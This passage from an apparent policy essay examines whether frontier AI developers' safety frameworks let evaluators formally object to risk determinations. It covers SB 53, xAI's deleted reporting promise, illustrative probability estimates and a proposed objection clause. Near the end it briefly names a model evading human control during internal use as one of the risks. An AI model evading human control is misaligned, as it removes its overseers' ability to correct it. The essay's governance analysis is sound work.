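A single reporting channel that every employee knows may work better than a special procedure that most people would use at most once in a career. Staff would not have to decide which kind of concern they have, and they may not need to be certain. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four developers said they explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, which would cover a lead who is only 65% confident.

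Most scientific disagreements also never need a formal channel, because colleagues settle them by arguing and running another test. Meta writes that findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" in a centralised review process that involves senior decision-makers. Where such discussions go well, a formal procedure could make them stiffer.

If discussion fails a few days before a release, the lead has to take a scientific argument to people who investigate misconduct, and many employees would rather say nothing. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. The sample was small, and none of these people worked at an AI company. Still,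 a whistleblowing channel seems likely to make that fear worse, because using it can put a colleague under investigation, while under an objection procedure the lead would only have to disagree.

### Legal caution

Under SB 53, a large developer could be liable for breaking any promise in its framework, so a careful lawyer would strike from the draft whatever the law does not require. A promise to answer an evaluator's objection before release is optional and would be easy to break by accident. If somebody forgot to reply on launch day, the company would have violated its framework even if the model were safe.

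Lawyers also worry about what a court might read later. If attackers used a model to make a weapon and the victims' families sued, the families' lawyers would want a signed memo from a week before release in which the person who ran the uplift study argued that the model had crossed the threshold.

The legal explanation is probably the best account of why a company with decent internal practice would publish nothing, but it does not fit all the evidence. Microsoft revised its framework a month after SB 53 took effect, listed the act among its reasons, and retained its promise to protect staff who report concerns. Meta added its planned protocol two months later. These promises may have added little to the companies' obligations, since SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous channel and forbids retaliation. A duty to answer scientific objections would be a new burden, so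 lawyers may still have kept it out of the frameworks.

The worry about courts is weaker than it looks, because without a procedure the lead will probably write an email or a chat message, and a court can demand those too. An objection with a careful reply might help the company show that its decision was reasonable, whereas an unanswered email would look bad. However, a procedure would produce more written objections, and clearer ones, and a company might reasonably fear the one that turned out to be right. That is a good reason for its lawyers to be cautious, but it should not reassure the public, which would want someone to have taken that objection seriously.

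### Candour inside the company

Doubts are often most useful before they are fully formed. In a private meeting, an evaluator can say that a result feels wrong before they can explain why, and a colleague may then find the error. If the company had to publish the number of dissenters, a chair might press for unanimity before the vote or stop inviting the people most likely to dissent. The published record would then show less disagreement than there was before the rule.

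This is a serious argument against disclosure, but it applies only weakly to the other four parts of the test. A company that accepted the argument could still privately record objections, answer them and let the objector appeal.

A company can also disclose an objection without publishing it in full. In its December 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it might give appropriate government agencies or vetted outside testers unredacted versions of material it redacts for the public. A company could share objections the same way. Meta promises that when it redacts a preparedness report, it will describe its reasons as far as it safely can, so it could withhold an objection's details and still acknowledge that there was one.

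Meta also promises to disclose "known issues that could hinder generalizing our safety testing to real‑world risks". Its evaluators must therefore already write about flaws in their tests knowing that the public may read about them, though criticising a test is easier than criticising a superior's reading of it. Anonymity is also harder to protect in small teams. If three people ran the biology study and the company reported that one of them disagreed, colleagues would have a one-in-three chance of guessing who it was. Publishing a single yearly total for all models would mostly solve this, but readers would not learn which model was in dispute.

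### Mistakes that nobody catches

The most worrying explanation is that the company has no way to discover that a determination was wrong. A committee that misreads a study is unlikely to find the mistake by rereading its own reasoning, and the person best placed to notice it is often the one who ran the study. At Google DeepMind and Amazon, a finding that a model is below every threshold also does not trigger the approval steps that a finding above one would, so a model wrongly judged to be below every threshold could be released without those approvals.

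That claim is too strong, because all five companies have other checks. Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, and several companies use outside testers or monitor their models after release. But these checks serve other purposes. Meta describes its launch review as demonstrating that "risks are sufficiently mitigated", which will not help much if the two officials have already rated the risk too low to need specific safeguards. An internal auditor may confirm only that the committee met and read the study. Monitoring after release can reveal misuse only after it has happened.

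It is fairer to conclude that the companies have published no check that starts from an evaluator's reasons for disagreeing. The companies would benefit from one too. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. A record of objections would be very useful for such a review. For example, if four evaluators in one year had disputed what counts as "expected harm at severe scale", the company would know which definition to rewrite.

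### How far silence should move an estimate

Some invented numbers help show how much these explanations matter. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI developers have an internal procedure for professional disagreement. Of those 100, 60 publish nothing about it. Of the 100 without a procedure, 95 publish nothing and five publish a promise they have not carried out.

An outsider who picks a silent company is picking from 155, of which 60 have a procedure. The probability that this company has one is 60/155, or about 39%, down from 50% before the outsider read the framework. In general, if p is the share of companies with a procedure, a the share of those that stay silent and b the share of the others that stay silent, the probability after silence is:

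pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Companies with a procedure (p) | Silent, of those with one (a) | Silent, of those without one (b) | Probability of a procedure, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| 50% | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 46% |
| 80% | 60% | 95% | 72% |
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 14% |

How much an outsider can infer from a missing provision depends mostly on how likely a company with a good objection procedure is to leave it out of its framework. That likelihood might be 90% if lawyers everywhere strike out optional promises, or if companies simply don't think of dissent as framework material, and the omission would then be almost no evidence either way. If a company with a good procedure would normally want credit for it, the likelihood might be 20%, and the omission would suggest that the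 company lacks one. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. Outside assessments give companies some reason to publicize a good procedure, but the reward is small because the Future of Life Institute's scoring has no item for staff objection procedures.

Publication would be much stronger evidence than silence. In the original example, 40 of the 45 companies that publish a promise have a procedure, so a published promise raises the probability that a company has one from 50% to 89%, while silence lowers it only to 39%.

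The same numbers are a reason not to conclude that none of these companies has a procedure. Microsoft's framework at least invites reports about how the company implements it, so this calculation covers only the other four. If each of them independently had a 39% chance of having a procedure, the chance that at least one did would be about 86%. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the companies face the same laws and read each other's frameworks, so their chances are not independent.

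### Deleting a promise

A deleted promise is usually stronger evidence of a deliberate choice than one that was never included. A company can omit a promise without having thought about it, but to delete one, somebody has to edit the text and somebody else probably has to approve the edit.

Suppose 100 companies have all published a promise of an anonymous reporting channel, and 80 of them actually run one. At the next revision, 8 of those 80 drop the promise while tidying up the text, and 10 of the 20 without a channel also drop it. Of the 18 companies that deleted the promise, 8 have a channel, so a deletion lowers the probability that a company has one from 80% to 44%. This is a much bigger drop than silence caused in the earlier example.

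Legal caution could undo most of that. If lawyers persuaded 32 of the 80 companies with a working channel to drop the sentence, those companies would account for 32 of the 42 deletions. The probability that a company that dropped the sentence has a working channel would then be 76%, barely lower than before.

xAI's deletion of its reporting promise is hard to place between these two cases. In December 2025 the company changed "we will allow" to "we allow", so someone had looked at the sentence only six months before it disappeared. That makes an accident less likely. On the other hand, SB 53 requires an anonymous channel anyway. If the starting figure were 95% for that reason, the first set of deletion rates would lower it only to about 79%. So xAI probably still has some channel, at least for its safety staff in California. The deletion is better evidence about how much the company wants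 to commit itself to in public. It is weak evidence about professional disagreement, which the old promise did not clearly cover.

Google DeepMind's removal of its councils' names is a milder case, because staff had never had a published right to object to those councils.

### What outsiders cannot tell

Whatever the reason for the silence, a reader of a safety report cannot tell whether a determination was unanimous or contested. The report can give the same result and conclusion in the same words whether everyone who worked on the uplift study agreed that the model was below the threshold or the lead and two colleagues argued against that conclusion until the night before release.

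This matters because contested findings are probably wrong more often. Suppose one finding in ten is contested, and 15% of contested findings are mistaken, compared with 2% of unanimous ones. Readers who cannot tell which findings are contested should give every finding the average 3.3% chance of being mistaken. They will then worry slightly too much about most models and far too little about the few on which evaluators disagreed.

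Other developers are among those readers, and several of them judge a model partly by what is already available elsewhere. A company can therefore cite a rival's doubtful release to argue that its own model adds little risk. A biologist at Microsoft would currently have no reason to suspect a problem with such a release, but if they knew that the rival's evaluators had been divided, they might look for safeguards that the rival added later, or test the model before relying on it as a baseline.

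An independent auditor could read the internal file on the public's behalf, which would avoid most of the problems with publishing it. However, the Future of Life Institute found that the updated frameworks of leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

### How companies treat people who object

A published procedure would not necessarily make it safe to object. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one of the most complete dissent procedures anywhere, yet the users of the procedure who answered the commission's 2016 survey felt that using it had hurt their careers.

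Research on ordinary workplace grievances points to the same conclusion. *Behavioral Outcomes of Grievance Activity* (Lewin and Peterson, 1999) compared employees who had filed grievances with colleagues who had not. The two groups had similar records beforehand, but afterwards those who had filed got lower performance ratings and fewer promotions, and more of them left. Grievances are usually about how a manager has treated the employee, so they may damage relations more than an argument about a confidence interval would. But a lead who objects is also telling powerful colleagues, shortly before a launch, that they are wrong about something important.

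OpenAI, which publishes its policy on raising concerns, dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident.

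A written policy does not help an outsider decide which account is right. Colleagues at OpenAI will decide for themselves what is safe to say, perhaps before the facts are clear. Colleagues at xAI will do the same, whatever a court rules on Devin Kim's dismissal.

A procedure can still be useful. If an evaluator is going to annoy a superior by objecting, it is better to have the objection and a reply on file. But low use of a procedure is ambiguous. If a company adopted one and received no objections in the first year, its committee may have been careful or its evaluators may have been afraid to object, and the company would need something like an anonymous survey to find out which.

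### The smallest clause that would pass

A rule that passes all five questions can be quite short. For example:

> An employee who worked on an evaluation may file a signed objection of up to two pages to any determination that relies on it. The Chief Scientist, who takes no part in determinations, will keep the objection on file with the determination and answer its main argument in writing before the model's external release. The employee may send the objection and the answer to the board's audit committee. The company's public report on the model will state how many objections remained unresolved at release. Nobody may penalise an employee for filing an objection.

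Another officer could take the Chief Scientist's place, as long as that person did not make the determination and can understand the science. The clause gives the objector no veto. The company can release the model once the Chief Scientist has replied, even if the audit committee has not yet read the papers.

In the invented case, the lead would write two pages on why a 21-point gain is meaningful, and the Chief Scientist might reply with the committee's counterarguments. The lead might still disagree, but the file would contain both arguments, and the model's report would list one unresolved objection.

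The first drawback is the time it takes to reply to objections. Suppose a company makes 200 determinations over several years and gets 10 of them wrong. Its evaluators object to 5 of the 10 mistakes and to 19 of the 190 correct findings, for a total of 24 objections. If each reply takes a senior scientist two days, the replies take 48 working days. If they lead the company to correct three of the five mistakes, that is 16 days per correction, which seems a reasonable amount of time for a finding about biological weapons. A company that assessed five models a year for four kinds of risk would make 20 determinations a year and, at the same rate, receive two or three objections.

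About four in five of these objections are wrong. A Chief Scientist who has answered a dozen mistaken ones may stop reading new ones carefully and start sending boilerplate replies. The right of appeal partly guards against this, although an audit committee is unlikely to include a biologist and would have to consult one.

Deadlines would also cause friction. An objection made on the morning of a launch would delay it, so the company would probably want a cut-off, such as two working days after the evaluator learns of the determination. The company would then have to tell evaluators about determinations promptly, which none of the five frameworks requires. Because releasing a model without replying to an objection would breach the framework, the company's lawyers might want it to promise only that the company will "normally" reply, but that would give the lead very little assurance of a reply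 in the cases that matter most.

The clause would not suit people who are afraid to sign an objection, so the company would still need its anonymous channel. The clause also covers only external release, but some of the risks in these frameworks, such as a model evading human control, can arise when staff use the model internally. Google DeepMind already requires approval for high-risk internal uses of some models, and it could give staff the same right to object at that step.

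Microsoft would have the least to add, because it already protects people who raise concerns and keeps a statement of doubts about each evaluation. Meta could add a staff objection clause to its unfinished reporting protocol. Companies that start from a template could put the clause under either "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" or "Record keeping" in METR's *Safety security framework* (2025).
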